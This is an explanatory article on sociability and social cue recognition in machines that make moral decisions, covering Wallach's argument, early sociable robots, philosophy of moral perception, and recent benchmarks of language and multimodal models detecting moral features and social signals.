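# Sociability and social cue recognition in machines that make moral decisions about people

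## What sociability means here, and where the requirement came from

Sociability, in the study of machines that make moral decisions, is the ability to recognise social cues and respond with cues that the people involved understand. This use of the term comes from Wendell Wallach, a consultant and ethicist at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. Wallach (2007) listed sociability among the abilities, besides reasoning, that a machine may need to make acceptable moral decisions about people. The subject belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to build moral considerations into a computer's choices, and draws on robotics and the psychology of how people read one another.

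A robot in a care home is about to lift a resident out of bed and into a chair. It asks whether she is ready. She says "yes, go ahead", but flinches and pulls back as the padded arms come near. The robot has to respond to these conflicting signals within a second or so.

The robot first has to detect the flinch. Its cameras or pressure sensors must pick up the movement, and its software must distinguish it from the ordinary shifting of someone settling herself for a lift. Then it has to interpret the movement. She may be afraid, her shoulder may hurt, the arms may be cold, or she may have changed her mind and find it awkward to say so. Next it has to decide whether to carry on, pause, ask again or call a member of staff, weighing how likely each explanation is against the harm of acting on the wrong one. Finally, it has to respond in a way she can follow. She may think it has broken down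 if it stops and stays silent, but if it draws its arms back a little and asks whether something hurts, she knows that it noticed the flinch and is waiting for her answer. A failure at any stage undermines the rest. Even a robot with excellent judgment will lift her if it can't detect the flinch or discards it as noise.

A social cue is an observable feature of behaviour, such as a glance, a pause or a tone of voice, from which others infer something about a person. A social signal is what one or more cues convey in context, such as reluctance, interest or distress. The flinch is a cue that may signal reluctance, but the same flinch from a resident startled by a slamming door would convey something else. Engineers often use the two words loosely, but the difference matters because a camera can record a flinch, while reluctance has to be inferred from the flinch and its context.

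Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute to others beliefs, desires and intentions that may differ from one's own. Suppose the resident believes she cannot stop the lift once she has said yes, but the robot's software records that she can stop it at any time. Unless the robot can represent that she may not know this, it will treat her silence as agreement. Finally, a human-facing role is a job in which a system deals directly with people, as in care, teaching, counselling or customer service.

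### Rules, learning and the faculties beyond reason

Wallach first gave his definition in a single sentence of a lecture in Florida in December 2006. Most of the lecture is about ways to build an artificial moral agent, a machine that takes moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. Wallach (2007) recounts in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* that Colin Allen, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, coined the term "artificial moral agent" with two colleagues in 2000. The term leaves open whether the machine is conscious or responsible for anything.

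One way to build such an agent is top-down, by programming the machine to follow a set of rules or an ethical theory, such as the Ten Commandments, utilitarianism or Isaac Asimov's laws for robots. Wallach saw two problems with this approach. Rules conflict, so somebody has to rank them. Every theory also runs into some version of the frame problem, the difficulty of limiting what a system must take into account before it acts, because applying even a simple principle requires understanding human psychology, knowing what actions lead to, and estimating whether the available information is enough. "Never lift a resident without her consent" is a good rule for the care robot, but it allows the robot to lift a resident who says yes but flinches. A programmer could add a clause about flinches, but she would then need clauses for a held breath, a stiffened arm and a glance at the door, and exceptions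 for the residents in whom these mean nothing.

The bottom-up alternative is to let the machine learn, by rewarding praiseworthy behaviour or by borrowing from evolution and child development. Wallach worried that nobody knows how to specify the goal for the evolutionary version, and asked how one would describe the survival of the "most moral". In the ward example, learning is also difficult because much of the feedback about a lift consists of the resident's reactions. A robot that misses flinches will log a frightening lift as a success and learn to repeat it.

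Wallach's third heading is supra-rational faculties, meaning faculties beyond the ability to reason. *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (Wallach, 2009) lists emotions, consciousness, social acumen and embodiment, which is having a body in an environment. *Consciousness and Ethics* (Wallach, Allen and Franklin, 2011) adds theory of mind, empathy and an understanding of what symbols mean, and allows that the list might grow. The category is loose, and its members differ widely. One can score a machine on reading faces, for example, but nobody agrees on how to test it for consciousness. The heading is also not quite a third method alongside top-down and bottom-up, because sociability is something an engineer could try to build with either, by writing rules about faces or by training on examples of them. Wallach thought that a working agent would have to combine all three, and that social skills,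 emotions and awareness were unlikely to be enough by themselves.

He and Allen made the case at book length in *Moral Machines* (2009). They set a fairly modest standard, "functional morality", in which a machine monitors its own behaviour for the harms it may cause and the duties it may neglect. Peter Danielson singled out this formula for praise in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The book sets aside whether the machine really understands what it is doing. For practical design, they write, "functional equivalence of behavior is all that can possibly matter", a line Beavers quotes in his own review of the book.

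The faculties a machine needs depend on the work it does. In the 2006 lecture, Wallach said that the lack of a body may make no difference to a computer that runs driverless trains or manages investments, but will affect many of the decisions made by systems that deal directly with people. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties*, Wallach made the same distinction for emotion. A financial system can calculate net welfare without emotional intelligence, while a service robot in a hospital or a home has to read the emotional states of the people around it. In the field's best-known puzzle, a runaway train will kill five workers unless someone diverts it towards one. The control system has to detect and count the workers, but their facial expressions don't affect the choice. A robot that looks after elderly people, however, must pick up, in Wallach's words, "the confusion on the faces"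 of those it works with.

Wallach observed that the right action in a social situation is often not fixed beforehand, and that the people involved work it out as they interact. For example, the resident consented to being lifted before the arms moved, but she can withdraw that consent by pulling away. A machine that cannot follow the exchange may keep lifting her after she has withdrawn it.

By 2011 the claim had become more definite. Wallach and colleagues wrote that agents in constrained domains will not need all of these capabilities, and perhaps not any, but that agents in social contexts will need an array of them. They reached this conclusion by thinking through cases. There was almost nothing to test it on at the time of the lecture, when Wallach told his audience that engineers had built "not much" in the way of moral machines so far.

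### The robots behind the idea

Machines that responded to people's feelings did exist, at least in the laboratory, and Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had named the field affective computing. Picard (1997), in *Affective Computing*, defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions", and argued that machines must be able to recognise and express emotion to communicate naturally with people. One of her examples is a colleague who turns up very late for an important engagement. You may lash out at her if she looks carefree, but forgive her at once and ask what happened if she looks harried and grieving. Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, recalled that people used to find the idea of affective computing ludicrous.

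Cynthia Breazeal, also at MIT, built Kismet, the machine most people then had in mind when they spoke of a sociable robot. In her 2002 book, *Designing Sociable Robots*, she described robots that would interact with people, and learn from them, in terms people already know. Kismet was a mechanical head about one and a half times the size of an adult's. Breazeal (2003) describes its design in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*. Of its 21 degrees of freedom, three directed its gaze, three turned and tilted the head, and fifteen moved the eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears. It had four cameras and a set of microphones, and its software could recognise a speaker's affective intent from tone of voice. It responded with gaze, facial expression, posture and babble. Three "drives" governed its behaviour, one for engaging people, one for engaging toys and one for resting, and each grew stronger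 until something satisfied it.

Breazeal modelled Kismet's interactions with people on those between an infant and a parent, hoping that people would eventually teach the robot as they teach one another. She evaluated whether people new to the robot could read its expressions, and whether it could perceive their cues and respond appropriately. The reviewer for American Scientist noted that Kismet's means of socialising were quite limited compared with a typical person's.

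Brian Scassellati, who worked with Breazeal on Kismet, studied theory of mind in his 2001 doctoral thesis. He started from two psychologists' accounts of how the capacity develops in children and looked for its simplest parts: detecting eye contact, telling things that move by themselves from things that something else has pushed, and attributing intent to moving objects. Scassellati held that to interact naturally with people, a machine must interpret their behaviour and display cues that let them interpret its own. Wallach's definition, some five years later, is essentially the same, and he cited Scassellati's work in the lecture. Wallach was cautious about the method, though. Engineers were breaking a large capacity into small tasks, and he thought only reassembling them, which he called the hard piece, would show whether the theory behind the breakdown was right.

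In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), Wallach, Franklin and Allen listed the work of Picard, Breazeal and Scassellati among projects that complement a system's ability to reason, but noted that these were "not specifically directed at designing systems with moral decision-making faculties". Breazeal's robot Kismet, for example, could respond to a harsh tone of voice, but nothing in its design concerned whether it had wronged anyone.

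Wallach described MedEthEx, a program by Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen that dealt with consent, which was also at issue in the care home. When a patient refused an operation that the doctor firmly believed would save his life, the program helped a user, such as a medical student, decide whether to accept the refusal or question the patient further. It covered only 16 possible cases, and the student still had to notice whether the patient looked frightened or confused.

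Wallach and his co-authors sketched how the two lines of work might be combined using LIDA, a computational model of human cognition from Stan Franklin's group. In LIDA, thousands of small processes called attention codelets each search the current situation for a particular feature and compete to bring what they find to the attention of the whole system. Wallach and colleagues expected that codelets sensitive to facial and vocal expressions would help gather information for moral decisions. In the lift, one such codelet would detect the flinch, which would then compete with the spoken yes for the system's attention. But nobody had fully implemented LIDA in 2011, so the combination was still only a proposal.

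Engineers can now use large language models, and multimodal models that take in images, sound or video as well as text. Kismet's makers had to build each perceptual skill separately, and the robot only babbled, but a single general-purpose model can take in a resident's face and words together and answer her in sentences.

### Two readings of "requirement"

Wallach and his colleagues write that machines will "need" sociability. They may mean that a machine needs sociability to do a certain job acceptably, or that it can't be a moral agent at all without it, and these two claims require different evidence.

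Most of the writing behind this requirement supports the claim that particular jobs call for sociability. Wallach held that the criteria for success in a given setting determine which faculties a machine needs there. A care robot that lifts residents while they flinch is bad at its job, whatever its philosophical status. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan later argued similarly that we will have to equip machines with moral skills as they become more involved in rich social contexts.

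Danielson's review offers the basis for an objection to requiring sociability. Writing about autonomy, he distinguished whether a robot is autonomous enough to do its job well from whether it meets the definition of an artificial moral agent, and he pointed out that engineers can also keep people safe by separating them from the machine or keeping a person in control of it. The runaway-train puzzle never arises for an elevator, because its enclosed shaft keeps everyone out of its path. Similarly, a care home could station a nurse beside the robot, or give the resident a handle that stops the robot's arms as soon as she lets go, and the robot would then have much less need to recognize a flinch. This objection seems fair for a single physical task with an obvious way to stop it, but it is much weaker for counselling or teaching, where following the other person's reactions is a large part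 of the work.

The claim about moral agency has less support in these texts. Wallach and colleagues wrote in 2010 that a sense of self, a theory of mind, a grasp of meaning and at least functional consciousness are "probably also prerequisites for full moral agency". They did not list sociability. Wallach suggested that theory of mind may depend on social aptitude, which could make sociability an indirect prerequisite, but both steps of that argument are tentative. The project of *Moral Machines* did not depend on this argument either. In a passage that Wallach (2010) read to an audience, the book compares artificial moral agents to chess programs, which can win tournaments but never get the credit. On this view, such agents might succeed even if nobody could ever hold them responsible for anything.

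In the early machines, sociability and moral reasoning were separate. Kismet had some sociability but no moral reasoning, and MedEthEx had some moral reasoning but no sociability. Whether either counts as an agent is a philosophical question about what moral agency is, and observing how well a robot lifts residents would not answer it. But researchers could test whether a care robot needs sociability by counting how often robots with and without it frighten residents on a ward or override a refusal.

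## Why moral decisions depend on noticing people's signals

The care-home robot could follow its consent rule exactly and still lift a resident who does not want to be lifted. The rule stops the robot only once it recognizes that her consent is in doubt, and does not specify how to recognize this. People often show reluctance without stating it, so a robot that misses these cues can act wrongly even if its principles are right.

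The argument depends heavily on the word "often". Missing cues does little harm when people say everything that matters or the machine can find it out some other way. The argument also concerns what happens to the resident and leaves open who is to blame. A robot that cannot detect a flinch may be no more to blame than a hoist, but it has still moved her against her will.

A version of this problem appears in debates about Kant, who held that people should act only on principles that everyone could act on. *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2022) traces one objection to Elizabeth Anscombe, who pointed out that the result of Kant's test depends on how the agent describes the action. A man who poisons a household of Nazis through their water can truthfully say that he is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the inhabitants.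 In the same way, "lifting a resident who said yes" and "lifting a resident who is pulling away" can both be true of a single lift. A rule about consent seems to permit the lift under the first description and forbids it under the second, but the robot will consider the second only if it has noticed her pulling away.

### Moral perception

Lawrence Blum, in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), complained that moral philosophers had concentrated on rules, choices and obligations and had largely ignored how people recognize a situation as a moral one. He wrote that someone may reason well, test her principles for impartiality and deliberate skilfully, but all of it "may be for naught" if she misperceives the situation.

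In his best-known example, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman stands nearby holding two full shopping bags. John notices only that she is standing, while Joan notices that she is uncomfortable and so has a reason to offer her seat. John may believe in helping people as firmly as Joan does, but he doesn't act on that belief because he doesn't realize anyone needs help.

Blum took up the theme from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension* (Ratajczyk, 2023) retells Murdoch's example of a mother-in-law who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife unpolished, pert and tiresomely juvenile, but treats her very well and lets none of this show. Then she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, decides to look again, and gradually comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. Murdoch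 called this kind of attention "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". She supposes that the daughter-in-law has emigrated or died, so that all the change happens in the older woman's mind.

The philosopher Christopher Cordner, whom Ratajczyk cites, stresses that the mother-in-law registers no more details than she did before. If he is right, better sensors solve only part of the problem. A carer who has labelled a resident "difficult" can see every flinch and interpret each one as further evidence of this, and a robot whose records carry the same label can do the same. Murdoch thought the ego was the main obstacle to seeing other people clearly, but even if a machine has no ego, it can still have a fixed picture of someone.

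John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that virtue is a kind of sensitivity. On his account, a kind person reliably detects when a situation calls for kindness, by something like perception. She acts solely because of what she detects, since an act done for her reputation would not count as kind. The sensitivity therefore explains everything she does out of kindness, and McDowell concludes that the virtue consists in this sensitivity. Many philosophers accept the weaker claim that being attuned to whatever is morally relevant in one's surroundings is part of being virtuous, whether or not the rest of McDowell's theory is true. *Attentional Moral Perception* (2022) calls this claim the "Virtuous Perceiver Thesis".

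McDowell thought kindness required more than being gentle with people's feelings. A kind person also has to be able to tell when someone is upset but the fact that matters is somebody else's right. For example, a resident may weep because the robot won't bring her the walking frame that belongs to the woman next door. The robot should notice her distress but still leave the frame where it is.

Onora O'Neill, a Kantian, gives perception a smaller role. She regards noticing as a preliminary to moral judgment, an "early warning system", because someone who has noticed bullying still has to decide whether to step in. Vaccarino Bremner replies that noticing often already settles much of the question, since a teacher who sees bullying has a reason to intervene, while one who sees teasing may laugh it off. The disagreement hardly matters for a machine in a classroom, because even O'Neill says that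 nobody can consider what to do about bullying they haven't noticed.

Engineers face a harder question about where a machine would learn what to look for. Barbara Herman, another Kantian, suggests that people acquire "rules of moral salience" through upbringing, and that these rules depend on culture. A machine would have to get its rules from its designers or its training data, and would inherit their gaps.

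The psychologist James Rest put noticing into a model that researchers could test. Narvaez (2009), in *Assessing Ethical Skills*, dates it to 1983 and says that educators have used it for several decades. Rest divided moral behaviour into four components:

1. Moral sensitivity is interpreting the situation: seeing what one could do, whom it would affect and how they would regard it.
2. Moral judgment is working out which of the possible actions is right.
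3. Moral motivation is putting moral values ahead of other values, such as one's own advantage.
4. Moral character is having the strength and skill to carry the action through.

A person can fail at any of the four components. John on the subway fails at sensitivity, so he never gets to use his judgment, motivation or character. Teachers of professional ethics score the components separately. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013), for instance, uses the records of 385 dental students who had taken a test of ethical sensitivity and separate measures of judgment, motivation and implementation.

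According to McDowell, anyone who sees a situation exactly as a kind person sees it will act kindly, and if he doesn't, some contrary desire has clouded his view. Rest allows that someone may see clearly that another person is hurt, judge correctly that he should help, and still put himself first. Rest's view is the safer one to assume when building machines, because an engineer can build a system that detects distress very well but ignores it when making decisions, or uses it to increase sales.

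### What cues tell a decision-maker

A machine in a human-facing role may need cues to settle at least six matters. The cases below are invented but ordinary.

| Matter | Case | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent or refusal | Care: a resident agrees to a change of blouse, then holds the one she is wearing closed with her hand. | Whether to go on undressing her |
| Distress | Counselling: a client says he is fine, but his answers have shrunk to single words and the gaps before them have grown. | Whether to continue the exercise or ask what has happened |
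| Confusion | Teaching: a pupil nods at every step of an explanation, then looks across at her neighbour's page. | Whether to move on or explain again |
| Vulnerability | Service: an elderly man phones his bank to move his savings, and somebody behind him whispers the answers. | Whether to make the transfer |
| Relationship | Care: a husband answers the questions meant for his wife, and she glances at him before she speaks. | Whether his word can stand for hers |
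| Role | Teaching: a voice tells a tutoring program to skip the test, in the manner of an older brother and not of a teacher. | Whether to obey |

In several of these cases, the person's answer alone points to the wrong decision. The resident agreed, the client said he was fine and the pupil nodded. In the cases about relationship and role, the cues are more about who is entitled to decide than about how someone feels.

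In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, the psychologist Bertram Malle of Brown University and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University offer a broader list of the capacities that ordinary people expect of one another in moral life. They call the whole set moral competence and divide it into five elements: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision and action, and moral communication. They distinguish moral competence from moral agency and allow that a robot may have some of the elements and lack others.

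A robot needs cues to know which norms apply, even if engineers can write the norms down without them. Malle and Scheutz write that people recognise a context from a combination of features, such as the place, the time of day, the roles and relationships of those present, and their goals. A question that is appropriate in a consulting room may be intrusive at the dinner table. People also update their norms by watching what others expect and punish, and much of this is unspoken. In a later chapter, *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz add that nobody could program the whole network of human norms in advance, so robots will have to learn the norms of the place where they work. A robot that can't see disapproval would have to learn them from explicit correction alone.

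Moral vocabulary depends least on social cues. The two researchers propose starting with a structured set of keywords for norms, violations and responses to violations, which a program could use to sort text.

Moral judgment requires social cues because blame depends on what a person was thinking. In one example, Sharon takes a T-shirt out of a store without paying, and about three-quarters of people judge that she did it intentionally. People no longer doubt this if they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, but they judge it unintentional if they learn that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room. The example states which of these happened, whereas a robot at the shop door would have to judge from her startled face when the alarm sounds, or ask her.

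Malle and Scheutz reject the view that a robot must feel other people's pain in order to act morally. If it reliably spares people pain by carefully considering their emotional states, they argue, few would insist that it was acting immorally. That seems right, but the robot still has to find out what those emotional states are, and in a care home much of the evidence is in faces and movements. Moral communication also requires the robot and the listener to exchange cues, because the robot has to judge whether a rebuke would be welcome from a machine of low standing and then whether the listener has understood it.

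### Tests of moral sensitivity in language models

Most of Malle and Scheutz's examples are sentences, as are the scenarios in most tests of moral skill in language models, so somebody has already looked at the scene and described it. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that the usual test stories make the model's task even easier. The stories leave out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, use words such as "steal" and "lie", and end with a dilemma, so the model has little left to pick out.

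In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues gave 12 published stories to six models and to members of the public. They asked each to name the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information might matter. 590 people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models beat the public at identifying the relevant features, and none of the six did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks.

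The second experiment used 12 scenarios that no model could have seen in training. They contained no morally loaded language, and the relevant features were scattered among irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. The other three models and professional philosophers did about as well as the public.

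The gaps were modest. The statistical method gives each system a score, β, and estimates that the system will beat the public's answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of −0.35 means it would beat the public's answer about 41% of the time, and DeepSeek's −0.14 means about 47%. The comparison also favored the public, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but took each model's first attempt. The experiment shows that a test can overstate a model's ability by pointing out signals the model would otherwise have to detect itself. All six models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

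In July 2026 several of the same researchers reported a more hopeful result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They built MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 short stories, and used it to test eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wanted to avoid human raters, who are expensive and increasingly paste in answers written by AI. They also didn't want to use one model to grade another, because the grading model would need the ability being tested.

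Their solution was to test for invariance, meaning that an answer stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. A model lists the morally relevant features of a plain story, then does the same for the story with noise added, such as an emotional but unrelated anecdote before it, irrelevant details within it, or an old chat about something else. If the noise makes no moral difference, a morally sensitive model should give substantially the same list both times.

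To compare the lists, the researchers used a separate program that turns text into a vector of 4,096 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. For each feature, the researchers found the closest match in the other list, then averaged the cosines. They also compared answers to unrelated stories, which gave a baseline of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. The models' average scores under noise were well above their baselines, at 0.80 to 0.86. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the baseline under several kinds of noise, so the method can detect failure. Noise changed how many features the models listed in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise, but the researchers think this mostly reflects how finely a model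 divides up the same content.

However, an average match score can hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists six features of a plain story, and five of them reappear in the noisy version with a match of 0.86. The sixth, that the patient seems reluctant, is missing, and its closest match scores only 0.61. The average is still about 0.82. Kilov and colleagues accept that their measure may be too coarse to detect some moral shifts, and that a model could score perfectly by giving the same stock answer to everything. This is close to what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as imitating the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. MORPH-1K measures stability, while the 2025 experiments compared the quality of answers, so a model that misses the same feature every time could do well on MORPH-1K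 and badly in the experiments.

A more serious limit for sociability is that the MORPH-1K prompt asks directly for the morally relevant features of the story. A good answer shows that a model can find them when asked. But a robot in the middle of changing a resident's blouse, or a tutoring program in the middle of a lesson on fractions, has to notice without being asked that a moral question has come up. John on the subway might well have passed MORPH-1K. If someone had asked him which features of the carriage were morally relevant, he would probably have looked round and mentioned the woman with the bags.

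One of the benchmark's examples shows how easily a social cue can be mistaken for noise. A woman called Anika wants to drop a family ritual for dividing up the care of older relatives, because she feels it pushes the same women into unpaid work. The noisy version adds a ticking clock, creaking chairs and "a soft sigh from her mother", and the benchmark treats all three as irrelevant. Two experts checked a sample of such additions and agreed almost completely that they made no moral difference. Yet Anika's mother may be one of those women, and her sigh may be the only comment she feels able to make. A model that interpreted the sigh as weariness could lose marks for instability.

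### When a question or a procedure will do

If the robot doesn't know whether the resident consents, it could ask her. Explicit questions and fixed procedures can provide much of the information that cues provide, and sometimes they do it better. A tutoring program can give the pupil a new problem and see whether she solves it, instead of judging whether her nod is sincere. A password can identify the teacher. A bank can delay every large transfer to a new account and call the customer back the next day, whether or not someone seemed to be prompting him. These procedures treat everyone alike and don't need software that interprets faces.

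McDowell gives a reason to doubt that procedures could ever be enough. He argued that, however subtle the code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. The bank's delay, for example, is wrong for a customer who has to pay for an urgent operation tonight. But McDowell was asking whether rules can capture what a virtuous person knows, and a designer has the easier task of judging whether a rule causes less harm than the best cue reader available. A crude rule may well cause less, particularly if its mistakes are easy to undo.

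A system has to notice that it is missing something before it can ask about it. In their 2025 experiments, Kilov and colleagues found that four of the six models beat the public at identifying further information that might matter in the published stories. In the new scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Flash still beat the public at this, even though it was among the worst at picking out the relevant features. A model that misses things but readily asks questions may be safer than one that misses things and carries on. But the researchers had again invited the models to say what was missing.

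Procedures are mostly sufficient when decisions are few and foreseeable, there is time to ask a question, and people can answer it freely. Booking desks, identity checks and most banking meet these conditions, as does much of teaching, where an exercise reveals more than a puzzled look. Personal care meets them poorly, because a resident with advanced dementia may not understand the question, and one who does can change her mind after answering, before she is next touched. Counselling meets them least well. A service can ask every client directly about thoughts of suicide, and probably should, but a client who is ashamed of such thoughts may deny them, and the counsellor can then judge only by how he answered.

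## Detecting cues in faces, voices, gaze and timing

A counsellor may have little to go on except a long pause, a flat voice or a glance away from the screen. Software must detect such cues before it can use them, and engineers call this work social signal processing. *Social signal processing*, by Alessandro Vinciarelli, Maja Pantic and Hervé Bourlard (2009), surveyed the field when it was still emerging.

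### Pipelines and general-purpose models

The classic system is a pipeline of separate programs. Cameras and microphones record the scene. One program finds the people in it, tracks them and matches each voice to a person. Another measures features of their behaviour, such as head angle, eyebrow height, vocal pitch and the length of each pause. The last program combines these measurements over time and outputs a label. It can pool all the measurements before classifying them, which lets it learn that a smile with a tense voice differs from a smile with a relaxed one. Or it can classify each channel, such as face or voice, separately and merge the results, which still works if a camera fails.

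Engineers still build such pipelines. *GRASP* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used one to label 749 hours of video of people in groups. One program draws a box around each person and tracks them between frames. A second finds the faces and matches each to a box, and a third estimates the point in the picture at which each person is looking. The software then subtracts the face's position from that point's position, so that someone walking across the room doesn't seem to be shifting their gaze. To measure whether a group is looking at the same thing, it takes the median distance *m* of everyone's gaze points from their centre and calculates exp(−α*m*), where α is a constant. The result is 1 when all the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they scatter. The software uses these measurements to identify events, such as two people looking at each other or one person following another's gaze.

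An engineer can inspect each step of a pipeline and find the one that failed, but each step depends on the one before. If the face detector loses a resident who has turned to the wall, the system can't estimate gaze. A pipeline also detects only what somebody thought to measure, so it will miss a held breath if it has no feature for one.

A multimodal model skips these separate steps. It converts the frames and sound into long lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the words, so nobody has to define facial features in advance. A carer can ask in plain English whether the resident seems reluctant, and the model can draw on the whole scene. However, no intermediate result shows what the answer is based on. The model may also receive very little of the video. Mathur, Thumu and colleagues (2026) gave their models one frame per second in *SOCIAL CAPTION*, and a flinch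 that lasts a third of a second can easily fall between two frames.

These models often do well on questions about social videos. In the tests by Mathur and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 82% correctly with the help of a transcript, against about 85% for laypeople. But a language model that saw no video scored 65% from the transcripts, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. In the more recent test *PsycheMME* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B scored 64% from the questions and answer options alone and 77% with video and speech. Much of a good score on such tests may therefore come from words and common sense. To measure detection, researchers need a test whose answers can't be inferred from the words.

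### Telling friends from strangers

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if two people in a conversation already know each other. The researchers cut a 20-second clip from each of 96 conversations, half between people who knew each other and half between people who had just met. Every pair was playing the same ice-breaker game, discussing questions such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic did not reveal the answer. Of the 26 models tested, nine received transcripts, twelve received audio and five, all from Google or Meta, received video with sound. Several of the 26 are the same model with different settings. About 90 people for each format answered the same question.

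| Format | Average person | Majority vote of the people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Sound | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the transcripts were nearly useless to everyone, as the researchers intended. With video, the crowd got five more of the 96 pairs right than the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a gap too small to be statistically reliable. The model did better than the average individual, which may be the fairer comparison for a care robot, since a resident usually has only one nurse at her bedside.

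Accuracy alone does not show an important difference between the crowd and the model. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments under uncertainty, separates how well an observer tells two cases apart (discrimination, *d′*) from how strongly it favours one answer regardless of the evidence (response bias, *c*). The theory assumes that each clip gives the observer an impression of familiarity, stronger on average for pairs who know each other, and that the observer answers "familiar" when the impression exceeds a cut-off. *d′* is the distance between the average impressions from the two kinds of pair, in standard deviations. *c* is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between those averages.

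Both follow from two proportions. *H* is the share of familiar pairs that the observer calls familiar, and *F* is the share of strangers that it wrongly calls familiar. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised 20 of the 48 familiar pairs and wrongly called 4 of the 48 pairs of strangers familiar. A standard correction for small samples adds half to each count and one to each total, which gives a hit rate *H* of 20.5/49 = 0.418 and a false-alarm rate *F* of 4.5/49 = 0.092. Their *z* values are −0.21 and −1.33, so *d′* is 1.12 and *c* is 0.77. The crowd had a *d′* of 1.16 and a *c* of 0.06.

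The crowd and the model were therefore about equally good at telling friends from strangers, but the model needed much stronger evidence to answer "familiar" and missed 28 of the 48 familiar pairs. The theory predicts that, with the same discrimination and no bias, the model would have got about 71% right, almost the crowd's score.

All five video models leaned towards "strangers", as did eight of the nine that read transcripts. Results from sound alone were mixed. Voxtral Mini called every pair familiar, while Qwen2-Audio answered "strangers" for every pair it judged. Two people picked at random usually are strangers, which could justify the lean, but Girard and colleagues doubt that the models have learned this, because the bias varies so much in size and even in direction.

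The same two numbers apply to a detector of distress. A detector biased towards "fine" produces misses, where it fails to act on real distress, and one biased towards "distressed" produces false alarms, where it acts on distress that isn't there. Engineers can easily move the cut-off, but this reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and reducing both requires better discrimination between the two states.

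People's accuracy rose by about 4.5 points when they had video as well as sound, while the highest model score stayed at 66.7%. Among the models that took both tests with extended reasoning off or at its default setting, Gemini Flash gained three points, but Gemini Pro fell from 66.7% to 57.3% and Muse Spark from 57.3% to 54.2%. Preliminary results in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (2026) also show no gain from video for a model made for robots. Gemini Robotics-ER identified social attributes in human-robot conversations with an accuracy of 0.38 from the transcript alone and 0.34 when it also had video frames. Girard and colleagues did not establish which visible cues helped people, so it is not yet known what the models overlook.

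### Gaze and timing

Part of the answer may be how people coordinate with one another. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called NEST from 1,208 clips of about 12 seconds each. The clips show young children, most of them with a parent or other caregiver. Annotators labelled the clips with the sound off, so the answers had to depend on what they could see. The accuracy figures below come from the public part of the benchmark.

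| Question | People | Qwen3.5 27B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 87.9 | 87.3 | 86.9 | 86.5 |
| Setting | 90.6 | 94.9 | 80.4 | 86.1 |
| Main activity | 67.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 76.9 |
| What someone is attending to | 88.7 | 91.7 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| Shared attention | 93.2 | 62.0 | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| What happens at a given moment | 95.3 | 67.3 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Whether someone reacted | 79.3 | 62.4 | 75.2 | 42.5 |
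| What caused a reaction | 86.1 | 76.7 | 70.5 | 72.3 |
| What an action led to | 94.0 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 54.8 |

Qwen3.5 27B, the best model overall, was better than people at identifying the setting and the activity, and slightly better at identifying what one person was attending to. But it was 31 points behind people on shared attention, where two people attend to the same thing. It could find a child's gaze or a mother's, but often failed to combine them. Models came close to people at detecting whether there was any reaction, with the smaller Qwen3.5 9B scoring 75.6%. They fell well behind at identifying what caused a reaction and, above all, what an action led to.

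The models did especially poorly on brief movements. When Huynh and colleagues asked what was happening at a given moment, the typical model was right about 44% of the time for actions shorter than a second and about 60% for actions of five seconds or more. They suspect that the models receive too few frames of a short action. The care robot could therefore miss a flinch, which lasts well under a second.

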